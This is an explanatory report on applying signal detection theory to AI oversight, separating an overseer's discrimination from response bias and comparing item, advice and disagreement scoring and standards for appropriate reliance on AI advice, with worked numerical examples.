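# Separating discrimination from bias when measuring reliance on AI in oversight

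## Why one score cannot show whether an overseer has improved

AI oversight is the checking of work that AI systems produce, such as code changes, factual claims or recommendations. The overseer is the person or AI model who gives the final verdict on that work, usually called a rater when the verdict is a rating. These verdicts are used to stop bad output, and developers also train models on them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that human judges' limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning can put systematic error into the training signal.

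Overseers often work with advice from a second AI, such as a label, a confidence figure, reasons or evidence. An evaluator, meaning whoever tests the arrangement, wants to know whether the advice helped, which is not obvious in advance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters judged whether sentences were factual and had access to several versions of an AI fact-checker. On one set of items, the AI alone did worse than the raters alone. Its advice on these items could have made the raters less accurate. The raters could also have ignored it, or the fact-checker's search results and quotations could have helped them even where its conclusion was wrong.

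Advice can change an overseer's accuracy in two ways. The overseer may become better at telling sound work from faulty work, or may only become more willing to reject (or approve) work regardless of its quality. Comparing accuracy with and without the advice is the natural test, but it cannot show which change occurred. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistical decision theory, measures each separately.

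### Four outcomes, two rates

Suppose the evaluator knows which items are faulty, perhaps because someone planted the faults. Every verdict then falls into one of four cells.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty item** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound item** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is awkward for oversight. In the theory, it means that the observer rightly reported no signal, which here means approving a sound item. In this table, the signal is a faulty item and the positive response is to reject it, but other choices are possible. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, the signal is correct advice.

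Two rates capture everything in the table except the number of items in each row. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the overseer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the overseer rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the share of sound items approved is 1 − F, so neither adds information.

Neither H nor F means much without the other. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but the participant may have an excellent memory or none at all. An oversight test containing only planted faults has the same defect, because an overseer who rejects everything will pass.

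Accuracy also depends on the base rate, b, the share of items that are faulty:

accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

The base rate depends on the batch of items, not on the overseer. Two evaluators can therefore test the same overseer on different batches and correctly report different accuracies.

### Evidence and threshold

Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, trace signal detection theory to the early 1950s, when engineers recast statistical decision theory as a theory of detection in response to problems in radar. Much of the work came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. Tanner and John Swets published a version for yes-or-no judgments in 1954, and psychologists,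 and later medical researchers, adopted it.

The theory assumes that an observer reduces everything noticed about an item to a single quantity, the strength of the evidence for a signal. For an overseer, this is roughly how suspicious the item looks. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but some faults are subtle, and some sound work is clumsy or unfamiliar. Plotting how often each level of suspicion occurs therefore gives two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for sound items a little to the left of the curve for faulty ones. The overseer sets a threshold for suspicion and rejects any item above it. H is the fraction of faulty items above the threshold, and F is the fraction of sound items above it.

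Signal detection theory applies even when the evidence is easy to perceive. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, applied it to people who read numbers off gauges and decided whether a system was working normally. Readings averaged 3 for a normal system and 4 for a malfunctioning one, with a standard deviation of 1.54 in both cases. The participants could read every number easily, but a reading of 3.5 could have come from either kind of system. The gauge's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 1/1.54, or about 0.65.

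With real overseers nobody can see the curves, so the evaluator has to work back to them from H and F. The tool for this is the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about +1 and z(0.16) about −1. Spreadsheets and statistics packages compute it directly. The two measures are then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, also called discrimination, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is written d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and is 0 for an overseer who cannot tell faulty work from sound work at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. An overseer with a negative c rejects work on weak evidence of a fault, while one with a positive c requires strong evidence. In this theory, "bias" refers only to the criterion and does not imply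 prejudice.

Published values of c can be compared directly only if they are measured from the same zero point. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from the centre of the no-signal curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves. In his worked example, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 no-signal trials, which gives a d' of 1.17 and a c of +0.39. Measured from the midpoint, c is −0.20 for the same data. This means the observer leans slightly towards "yes", but a reader who assumed that +0.39 was measured from the midpoint would conclude the opposite.

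Reversing the formulas gives every pair of H and F possible at a given level of sensitivity. Plotted with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, these pairs form a bowed line called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An overseer who becomes more willing to reject items moves up and to the right along the curve, catching more faults but also raising more false alarms. An overseer who gets better at telling faulty items from sound ones moves to a different curve, closer to the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0.

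All this assumes that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. A single pair of H and F cannot test that assumption, because the formulas convert the pair into two values whether or not it holds. Wixted notes that ROC curves from real data often depart from the equal-width pattern. For applied work, he describes the area under the ROC curve as a more robust measure because it does not depend on the two curves having a particular shape, but an evaluator needs several points on the ROC curve to estimate it well.

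### Two raters with the same eye for faults

Suppose rater A catches 84% of faulty items and rejects 50% of sound ones, while rater B catches 50% of faulty items and rejects 16% of sound ones. For A, z(H) is 0.99 and z(F) is 0, so d' is 0.99 and c is −0.50. For B, z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −0.99, so d' is again 0.99 and c is +0.50. The two raters are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, but they sit at different points on the same ROC curve.

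If half the items are faulty, both raters are right 67% of the time. If only a tenth are faulty, their accuracies differ. Out of 1,000 items, A catches 84 of the 100 faulty ones and approves 450 of the 900 sound ones, so A is right 53% of the time. B catches 50 and approves 756, so B is right 81% of the time. An evaluator who saw only those two percentages would think B was a much better judge, but a rater who approved every item without reading it would score 90%.

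The pattern is easier to see along the whole curve. Every row below describes an overseer with a d' of exactly 1.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, half faulty | Accuracy, a tenth faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 93% | 69% | 62% | 37% |
| −0.5 (rater A) | 84% | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| +0.5 (rater B) | 50% | 16% | 67% | 81% |
| +1.0 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 87% |

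Balancing the batch reduces the effect of bias on accuracy but does not remove it. In the column for half-faulty batches, accuracy still varies by seven points, and it can vary more at higher sensitivity. Wixted compares two people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new items. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, although both have a d' of about 2.

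Equal accuracy does not imply equal discrimination either. A rater who rejects 98% of faulty items and 64% of sound ones is right 67% of the time on a half-faulty batch, as A and B are, but has a d' of 1.70. This rater distinguishes faulty items from sound ones far better than A and B do, but is no more accurate because they reject so many sound items.

In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Together, these rates give a d' of 1.13, slightly above that of raters A and B, and a c of +0.72, which suggests a reluctance to flag errors. The 44% catch rate alone therefore doesn't show poor discrimination. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the experts would have caught about 71% of the errors but raised false alarms on about 29% of the correct outputs. Part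 of the apparent reluctance comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a catch only when an expert rated their agreement with the output at 2 or lower. A higher cut-off would have raised both rates.

Shifts of this kind also appear when experimenters change what the overseer sees. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of them faulty, and varied how much the recommending assistant claimed to have verified. When the evidence wasn't labelled with the restaurant it described, accuracy fell from 80% when the assistant gave no account of its checks to 70% when it gave the most elaborate one. The overseers could still spot faults, catching at least 99% throughout, and d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. But false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, and c went from −0.94 to −1.58. The d' values are rough because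 they rest on a handful of misses, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether a theme was present in a set of words, some with an AI's recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a plain recommendation had a criterion c about 0.19 lower than people who worked alone, so they needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. The standard measures of how far people rely on advice do not solve this problem, because they change with the criterion.

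### A 70% rater with an 85% adviser

In a simple example, an unaided rater is right on 70% of faulty items and 70% of sound ones, so H is 0.70, F is 0.30, d' is about 1.05 and c is zero. An AI adviser labels each item faulty or sound and is right on 85% of each kind, so its d' is about 2.07 and its c is also zero. Their errors are independent within each kind, so the adviser is equally likely to be wrong whether the rater is right or wrong.

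Multiplying the percentages shows how the two line up over 1,000 items.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater right** | 595 | 105 |
| **Rater wrong** | 255 | 45 |

The rater and the adviser are each as accurate on faulty items as on sound ones, so these proportions hold at any base rate. They disagree on 360 items. Switching to the adviser's label would correct a mistake by the rater on 255 of those and introduce one on the other 105. Treating their errors as independent may overstate how much the adviser can help, because an item that misleads a person may well mislead a model for the same reason, and shared errors would leave the adviser fewer of the rater's mistakes to correct.

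The arrangement resembles the full version of O'Brien and Feldman's experiment. Participants had four gauges with a combined d' of about 1.3, plus advice from an automated expert whose d' the experimenters varied from 0.19 to 2.77. The participants' own sensitivity rose with the expert's, in a pattern that ruled out their using only the gauges or only the advice. Advice can therefore improve discrimination, but it may not, and the catch rate alone cannot show whether it has.

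Suppose the rater catches 80% of faulty items with the advice on screen, up from 70% without it. If the false-alarm rate has stayed at 30%, d' has risen from 1.05 to 1.37 and the rater is telling the items apart better. If false alarms have climbed to 42%, d' is still about 1.05, and the advice has only made the rater more willing to flag items, moving c from zero to about −0.32.

In that second case, the effect on accuracy depends entirely on the share of faulty items in the batch. If 80% are faulty, as might happen in a test set built around planted errors, the advice raises the rater's accuracy from 70% to 76%, and the evaluator will report that it works. If only 10% are faulty, the same advice lowers the same rater's accuracy from 70% to 60%.

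## Choosing what counts as a detection

The examples so far mostly count a faulty item as the signal and a rejection as the positive response. An overseer who sees advice also judges whether to follow it, and an evaluator can calculate H, F, d' and c for that judgment too. The two sets of results differ, sometimes in opposite directions. The evaluator has to choose which judgment to measure before the test begins, because the choice determines what data to collect.

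### Three ways to score the same verdicts

| | Signal | Positive response | Data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item scoring** | A faulty item | The overseer rejects it | True status of each item, final verdict | How well do the final verdicts separate faulty work from sound work? |
| **Advice scoring** | Correct advice | The final verdict agrees with it | The same, plus the advice on each item | Does the overseer end up agreeing with correct advice more often than with wrong advice? |
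| **Disagreement scoring** | Correct advice that contradicts the overseer's first answer | The overseer switches to it | The same, plus the first answer | When the two conflict, does the overseer switch in the right cases? |

Item scoring needs the shortest records, but somebody must decide which items are faulty, and the result depends on that decision. *EduPanel* altered 34 of the AI judge's scores by at least two points each, then discarded eight because the experts had no clear consensus or spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. With false alarms at 10%, these rates give a d' of 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41, so the same experts look almost twice as sensitive if only the largest errors count as faults.

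Item scoring also gives credit for a rejection made for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues checked for this by recording whether the overseer named the requirement that the bad recommendation violated, and the overseer did so in 98% of hits.

Advice scoring requires the evaluator to turn each piece of advice into a verdict, which can be difficult when the adviser hedges. One of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* came from an experiment in which ChatGPT fact-checked news headlines and was unsure about 65% of the true ones. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, which put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. A different rule would have moved many headlines out of the wrong-advice group.

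Disagreement scoring also needs the overseer's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes that can follow a disagreement, which match the four cells of signal detection. Switching to correct advice is a hit, refusing correct advice is a miss, switching to wrong advice is a false alarm, and refusing wrong advice is a correct rejection. The reliance metrics RAIR and RSR use the same four cells.

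Some experiments don't record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* uses an unaided control group to estimate how often people accept the advice. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on an item but only 30% of advised people do, disagreement is a quarter lower, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25%. This rate is a group average and doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

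### Noticing an error and acting on it

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) give the main argument for treating oversight as a detection problem. Laws and guidelines call for human oversight to reduce the risks of using AI. An overseer can only reduce the risk from a bad output by noticing the problem and acting on it, so effective oversight consists of reliable error detection followed by effective intervention. They propose signal detection theory for the detection part.

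Noticing a fault and acting on it can fail separately. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation) and "causal power" (being able to change the outcome) as distinct conditions, and gives a malfunctioning stop button as an example of missing causal power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. A miss in item scoring may therefore be a fault that the overseer never saw or one that they saw and let through, and the final verdict alone cannot distinguish the two.

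After seeing each AI score, the experts in *EduPanel* rated how far they agreed with it and could revise their own earlier score. The agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct outputs fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, meaning that a planted error drew less agreement than a correct output 77% of the time. The revisions barely separated them, since experts revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output. The low revision rate for planted errors isn't necessarily a failure to intervene, because keeping one's own score is often the right response to a bad suggestion. But an evaluator who recorded only the revisions would have seen little sign that the experts noticed the errors.

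*Beyond AI advice* takes its approach from Langer, Baum and Schlicker but reverses the labels, so that correct advice is the signal and accepting it is the positive response. If the AI output under review is itself the advice, the reversal changes only the sign of c. For example, a reviewer who accepts 90% of correct outputs and 56% of planted errors is catching 44% of errors with 10% false alarms. The d' is 1.13 under either labelling, but c is +0.72 when errors are the signal and −0.72 when correct advice is. A reader comparing criteria across papers therefore has to check which labelling each one uses. If one AI produces the work and a second gives advice about it, reversing the labels does not convert one scoring into the other, because a faulty item and a wrong piece of advice are different events.

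### Unfair outputs need a standard first

Langer, Baum and Schlicker use "error" for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An evaluator can usually check accuracy against a known answer, but can judge fairness only after someone chooses a standard, and reasonable people choose different ones.

The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for US courts, shows how much this choice matters. Lippert-Rasmussen recounts in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that critics called the software unfair because its false-positive rate was higher for black offenders than for white ones. Some defenders replied that fairness requires only calibration, meaning that a given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group.

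A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose it labels 500 of 1,000 people in group A as high risk, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of the rest, so the label means the same thing in each group and the tool is calibrated. But of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend, the tool labelled 200 high risk, a false-positive rate of 33%. In group B, it labelled 80 of the 720 who do not reoffend high risk, a rate of 11%. An overseer who reports this tool as unfair scores a hit under the critics' standard and a false alarm under the defenders'.

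A standard for groups also changes what counts as an item. No single prediction in that example is unfair under either standard, and the pattern appears only across many predictions. Gaube and colleagues therefore place monitoring of group fairness in a slower layer of oversight that uses data from days or weeks of decisions. The 2,000 predictions above count as one item with one verdict, so a test with enough items to estimate H and F would need a great many decisions.

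There is little data on how well people detect unjust treatment based on group. Jakob (2026) notes that researchers have often speculated about sensitivity and response bias in these judgments, and analyzes how people detect gender discrimination as a first step towards measuring both.

### What copying does to each score

The example of the 70% rater and the 85% adviser shows how far the scorings can diverge. Out of 1,000 items, the adviser is right on 850, and the rater's first answer conflicts with the advice on 360. The table compares four ways the rater could respond to the advice. In all four, the rater keeps the first answer when the adviser agrees with it. The selective rater switches on 60% of the conflicts where the adviser is right and on 20% of those where the adviser is wrong.

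| Use of the advice | Final accuracy | Item-scored d' | Agrees with correct / wrong advice | Switches to correct / wrong advice after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 1.05 | 70% / 30% | 0% / 0% |
| Switches on a random half of disagreements | 78% | 1.51 | 85% / 65% | 50% / 50% |
| Switches selectively | 83% | 1.92 | 88% / 44% | 60% / 20% |
| Copies it | 85% | 2.07 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

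Copying nearly doubles the item-scored d', from 1.05 to 2.07, and gives the best final verdicts of the four, but the discrimination behind those verdicts is the adviser's. Under advice scoring, H and F are both 100%. The copier agrees with every label and so catches none of the adviser's 150 errors, although the same rater working alone was right on 105 of those items. Equal rates mean no discrimination, though d' itself cannot be computed without a correction because the function z has no finite value at 100%.

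A rater who ignores the advice can also score well. With only two possible verdicts, a rater's answer matches correct advice whenever it is right and wrong advice whenever it is wrong. A rater who is right 70% of the time without reading the advice therefore "accepts" 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, for an advice-scored d' of 1.05. An evaluator who reports that overseers accepted good advice much more often than bad has shown nothing about their use of advice until the evaluator subtracts how often unaided raters would have agreed with each.

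In the second row, switching at random raises the item-scored d' from 1.05 to 1.51, because the adviser is usually right, but lowers the advice-scored d' from 1.05 to 0.65, because the rater now agrees with much more wrong advice. An evaluator who scored by item would report an improvement and one who scored by advice would report a decline, though both would have calculated d' correctly.

Two formulas connect the scorings. Write a for the share of correct advice that the rater's first answer already matched, and h for the rate of switching to correct advice after a disagreement. Then, under advice scoring,

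H = a + (1 − a) × h

The same formula gives F from the figures for wrong advice. For the rater who switches on a random half, H is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 85%, and F is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%. If q is the adviser's accuracy, the accuracy of the final verdicts is

accuracy = q × H + (1 − q) × (1 − F)

This is the earlier accuracy formula with the adviser's accuracy in place of the base rate. Agreeing with everything scores 85% here because the adviser is right 85% of the time, just as approving everything scored 90% when a tenth of the items in the batch were faulty.

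*Beyond AI advice* illustrates why an unaided comparison is needed. It compares two ways of settling a disagreement between a person and an AI. In the first, the person sees the AI's answer and may switch to it. Across the datasets, people switched to 34% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.43. In the second, another person, who has not seen the AI's answer, judges the case afresh. These tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, for a d' of about 0.48. So people who saw the AI's answers separated right from wrong ones no better than people who had not seen them. The comparison is imperfect because the advised group had already committed to the opposite answer and both d' values come from averages over very different tasks.

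### Advice that leans towards "sound"

The 85% adviser in the example errs equally often on faulty and sound items. Suppose another adviser has the same d' of 2.07 but leans towards calling work sound, with a c of +0.50. It flags 70% of faulty items and 6% of sound ones. A rater who copies it catches as many faults as before, but their false alarms fall from 30% to 6% and their item-scored criterion moves from zero to +0.50.

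Partial copying moves c part of the way toward the adviser's. If the rater takes this adviser's label on a random half of the items and answers the rest alone, H stays at 70% and F falls to 18%, so d' is 1.44 and c is +0.19. The whole shift comes from the adviser's labels, because the rater demands as much evidence as before on the items they judge themselves. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the advice had made the rater more lenient. Scoring the adviser's own labels alongside the rater's verdicts would reveal the source of the shift. Advice scoring would not reveal it for a rater who always copies, because their H and F are both 100% whichever way the adviser leans.

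One-sided advice shifts an overseer's verdicts in its own direction only if the overseer follows it, so the direction of the advice is not enough to predict the direction of the shift. Chen and colleagues attached accounts to restaurant recommendations, and these always argued that the recommendation was sound. Yet when the evidence carried no restaurant labels, one of the five overseers rejected 58% of correct recommendations when given no account and 96% when given the most elaborate one. Two others also rejected more, and two hardly changed.

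### Matching the scoring to the aim

Item scoring is the right choice if the aim is good final labels, for instance because a developer will train a model on them. A label has the same effect on training regardless of whose judgment produced it, and the copier is the best rater in the table on this measure.

The copier is a poor choice if the aim is for the overseer to add something. The EU's data protection authority, EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", and a copier leaves those decisions unchanged. Advice scoring suits this aim because it counts both the adviser's errors that the overseer stops and the correct advice that the overseer overrules. The selective rater stops 84 of the 150 errors but overrules 102 of the 850 correct labels. The rater therefore produces 18 more wrong verdicts per 1,000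 items than the adviser would alone, even though it discriminates between right and wrong advice better than any other rater in the table.

Whether that counts as failure depends on the baseline. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two criteria for success. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. In the experiment, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. At the start, their accuracy with the AI was 81%, below the AI's 90%, so they failed the first criterion. In the final block it was 58%, which met the first criterion because the AI was always wrong, but failed the second because they were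 more accurate before seeing its advice. Under advice scoring, H cannot be calculated for that block because it contained no correct advice, and F alone (42%) cannot separate people whom the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway.

Disagreement scoring is best for studying how overseers handle conflict, for example when deciding whether to send disputed items to a second person. It excludes agreement that raters would have reached without the advice, so a rater who ignores the advice scores zero on both rates. But it covers only the disputed items, which were about a third of cases in *Beyond AI advice* and are 360 of the 1,000 in the example. On another 45 items in the example, the rater and the adviser make the same mistake, which even perfect handling of disagreements would not correct.

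## Working out how much reliance would be right

No real overseer settles every disagreement correctly, so an evaluator needs a standard for how often an overseer should side with the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names two standards that researchers use. Outcome-graded reliance judges each decision by how it turned out, and strategy-graded reliance judges it by whether it was the best choice given the information available at the time. The same overseer can do well by one standard and poorly by the other.

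### Grading each decision by its outcome

Under the common, outcome-graded definition, an overseer relies appropriately by accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten applied this definition to the final decisions. Another ten used a version with disagreement scoring from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). The other two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. All of these measures require knowing the right answer to each case.

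The definition is easy to apply because the evaluator needs only the verdicts and the truth, not a theory of what the overseer knew. It is also hard to fault as an ideal, since an overseer who always met it in a yes-or-no task would never be wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) accordingly write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, to complement an AI, a person must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct.

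Schemmer and colleagues argue that how people should rely on an AI depends on the kinds of error it makes. If its errors are random, nobody can spot them, and the best policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. If some errors have a recognisable pattern, a blanket policy misses errors the person could have caught, and only judging case by case can make the pair better than either alone. They concentrate on this second situation. They accept that a perfect score is probably unattainable, and they formally define reliance as appropriate when the pair outperforms both the person and the AI.

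Another argument appeals to the purpose of oversight. Raees and Papangelis object that someone who follows an accurate system on every decision may perform well but is merely complying. With a looser definition, an organisation could pass off rubber-stamping as a check and excuse almost any missed fault as a reasonable bet that went wrong.

### Grading the bet

Fok and Weld raise two objections to grading by outcome. First, nobody can know whether their reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. Under this definition, a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and is unlucky has relied inappropriately. Second, the definition can treat identical decisions differently. Suppose two loan applications have the same features and the AI recommends approving both. If the lender accepts both recommendations and only one borrower repays, relying on the AI counts as appropriate for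 that loan and inappropriate for the other.

Their alternative is to accept advice when the AI is expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should take the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes good reliance as calibrated to the AI's capabilities, but then defines appropriate reliance as relying on the AI when it is correct.

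The same question arises when investigators assign blame. In 2011 the bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many false alarms such systems raise. They propose scoring a past action by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action, using only the information the person had at the time.

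The weak point of this approach is that somebody has to decide what that information was. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the features of the case, the recommendation itself and the AI's track record. An AI that rarely raises false alarms should be trusted more when it raises an alarm. Fok and Weld also argue that explanations seldom add much unless they let the person verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does. Signal detection theory gives an explicit calculation of how much an overseer should rely on the AI, given their own evidence, the AI's label and its track record.

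### The best threshold

The overseer should reject an item when the expected harm from approving it is greater than the expected harm from rejecting it. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, that means rejecting anything more than 50% likely to be faulty. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to one in eleven, or about 9%.

To turn that into a threshold on suspicion, the overseer needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often faulty items look exactly this suspicious than sound items do. On the two bell curves, it is the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound one. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds, b/(1 − b), gives the odds that this particular item is faulty. The overseer should therefore reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds

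β = (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a general form that also assigns values to correct decisions. With equally wide bell curves and zero at their midpoint, the likelihood ratio at position x is e raised to the power d' × x. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

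c = ln(β) / d'

If half the items are faulty and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 1 and the best c is zero. If only a tenth are faulty, β is 9 and its natural logarithm is 2.20. The unaided 70% rater, with a d' of 1.05, should then move to a c of +2.09, where they would catch only 6% of the faults. An overseer with a d' of 2.07 would need to move only to +1.06. The weaker rater has to move further because, for them, a given increase in how suspicious an item looks is weaker evidence that it is faulty.

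### A separate threshold for each label

An adviser's label changes the odds that an item is faulty, so it changes the best threshold. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people who use a yes-or-no aid hold two criteria, one for each answer. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this "contingent criterion" model as the most common account of how people use such aids.

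In the running example, an adviser that is right 85% of the time helps a rater who is right 70% of the time. Suppose half the items are faulty and both kinds of error cost the same. An item the adviser flags has an 85% chance of being faulty, so β is 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. Its natural logarithm is −1.73, and dividing that by the rater's d′ of 1.05 gives a criterion of about −1.65. For an item the adviser labels sound, the same steps give +1.65.

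These thresholds are demanding. If an item lies one unit on the sound side of the midpoint, a rater working alone should put the chance of a fault at 26% and approve it. If the adviser has flagged the item, the chance is 67% and the rater should reject it, despite their own impression. They should override a flag only when their evidence lies more than 1.65 units on the sound side of the midpoint.

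The supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the resulting hit rate as a mixture of items the adviser flagged and items it did not:

H = Hₐ × Φ(d'/2 − c₁) + (1 − Hₐ) × Φ(d'/2 − c₂)

Here Hₐ is the adviser's hit rate, c₁ and c₂ are the rater's criteria after the adviser says "faulty" and "sound", and Φ is the inverse of z. The formula for F is the same, except that the adviser's false-alarm rate replaces Hₐ and −d'/2 replaces d'/2. The best rater rejects 98.5% of the faulty items that the adviser flagged and 12.9% of those it missed. H is therefore 85.7% and F is 14.3%, so the rater is right 85.7% of the time, compared with 85% for the adviser alone.

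Across 1,000 items, this rater overrules about 19 wrong labels and 12 correct ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the appropriate level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which an ideal decision-maker would take the AI's side. In this case, that share is 328 of the 360 disagreements, or 91%.

The gain over the adviser is small because the rater is much weaker than the adviser. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with a d' of 1 and an equally sensitive yes-or-no aid can reach about 1.3 together, but with an aid whose d' is 2, the pair reaches only about 2.06. They also show that the two thresholds need not move by equal amounts. In their example, the aid raises alarms readily, so an alarm is weaker evidence than silence. The best response is to lower the threshold by 0.63 after an alarm and raise it by 1.01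 when there is none.

A yes-or-no label also discards information, because it makes a near-certain fault look the same as a marginal one. If the adviser passed on the full strength of its evidence, ideal combination would give

d' = √(1.05² + 2.07²) = 2.32

and an accuracy of 87.7%. This benchmark assumes that the rater's evidence and the adviser's are independent once the item's true status is fixed. If they had a correlation of about 0.5 instead, the rater's evidence would add nothing to the adviser's.

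People may not use the extra detail either. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was 93% accurate. Participants did about equally well whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed how strong its evidence was. Either way, their sensitivity was well below the ideal and closest to the predictions of the two least efficient of seven models.

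### The best rater over-relies

The rater with the best two thresholds accepts 131 of the adviser's 150 wrong labels (87%), all of which are over-reliance under the outcome-graded definition. The table compares this rater with three other raters, including the selective rater from the earlier example.

| Rater | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective rater | 88% | 44% | 83.2% |
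| Criteria of −1.0 and +1.0 | 94% | 68% | 84.3% |
| Criteria of −1.65 and +1.65 | 99% | 87% | 85.7% |
| Copies every label | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |

The selective rater is better at telling right advice from wrong, with an advice-scored d' of 1.33 against 1.05 for the best rater. But the selective rater is less accurate, because they overrule the adviser on too little evidence.

The rater in the second row is less accurate than the adviser and would do better by following it more. But of the rater's roughly 157 errors per 1,000 items, 102 came from accepting wrong advice, so an evaluator using the common definition would diagnose over-reliance and urge more scepticism. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published experiments. The human-AI team did worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations. They resolve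 the contradiction by measuring the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases.

A rater should therefore become readier to reject an item after the adviser flags it, and the evaluator has to work out whether this shift in criterion was too small or too large. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran an experiment close to the running example, in which students inspected rectangles and rejected the long ones as defective, with help from a red or green light. For students with a d' of about 1 and a light with a d' of 2.3, the best gap between the two thresholds was 3.9, but the students' average gap was 2.0. Their combined d' was also 2.0, below the light's 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal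 detection* (2021) reports the same tendency more generally: people used an aid almost optimally when it was close to chance and very inefficiently when it was reliable.

The same reasoning applies to gains. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the outcome-graded score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell the two apart. If most advice is right, following it more often raises the score. That may still be an improvement if people were following it too little before.

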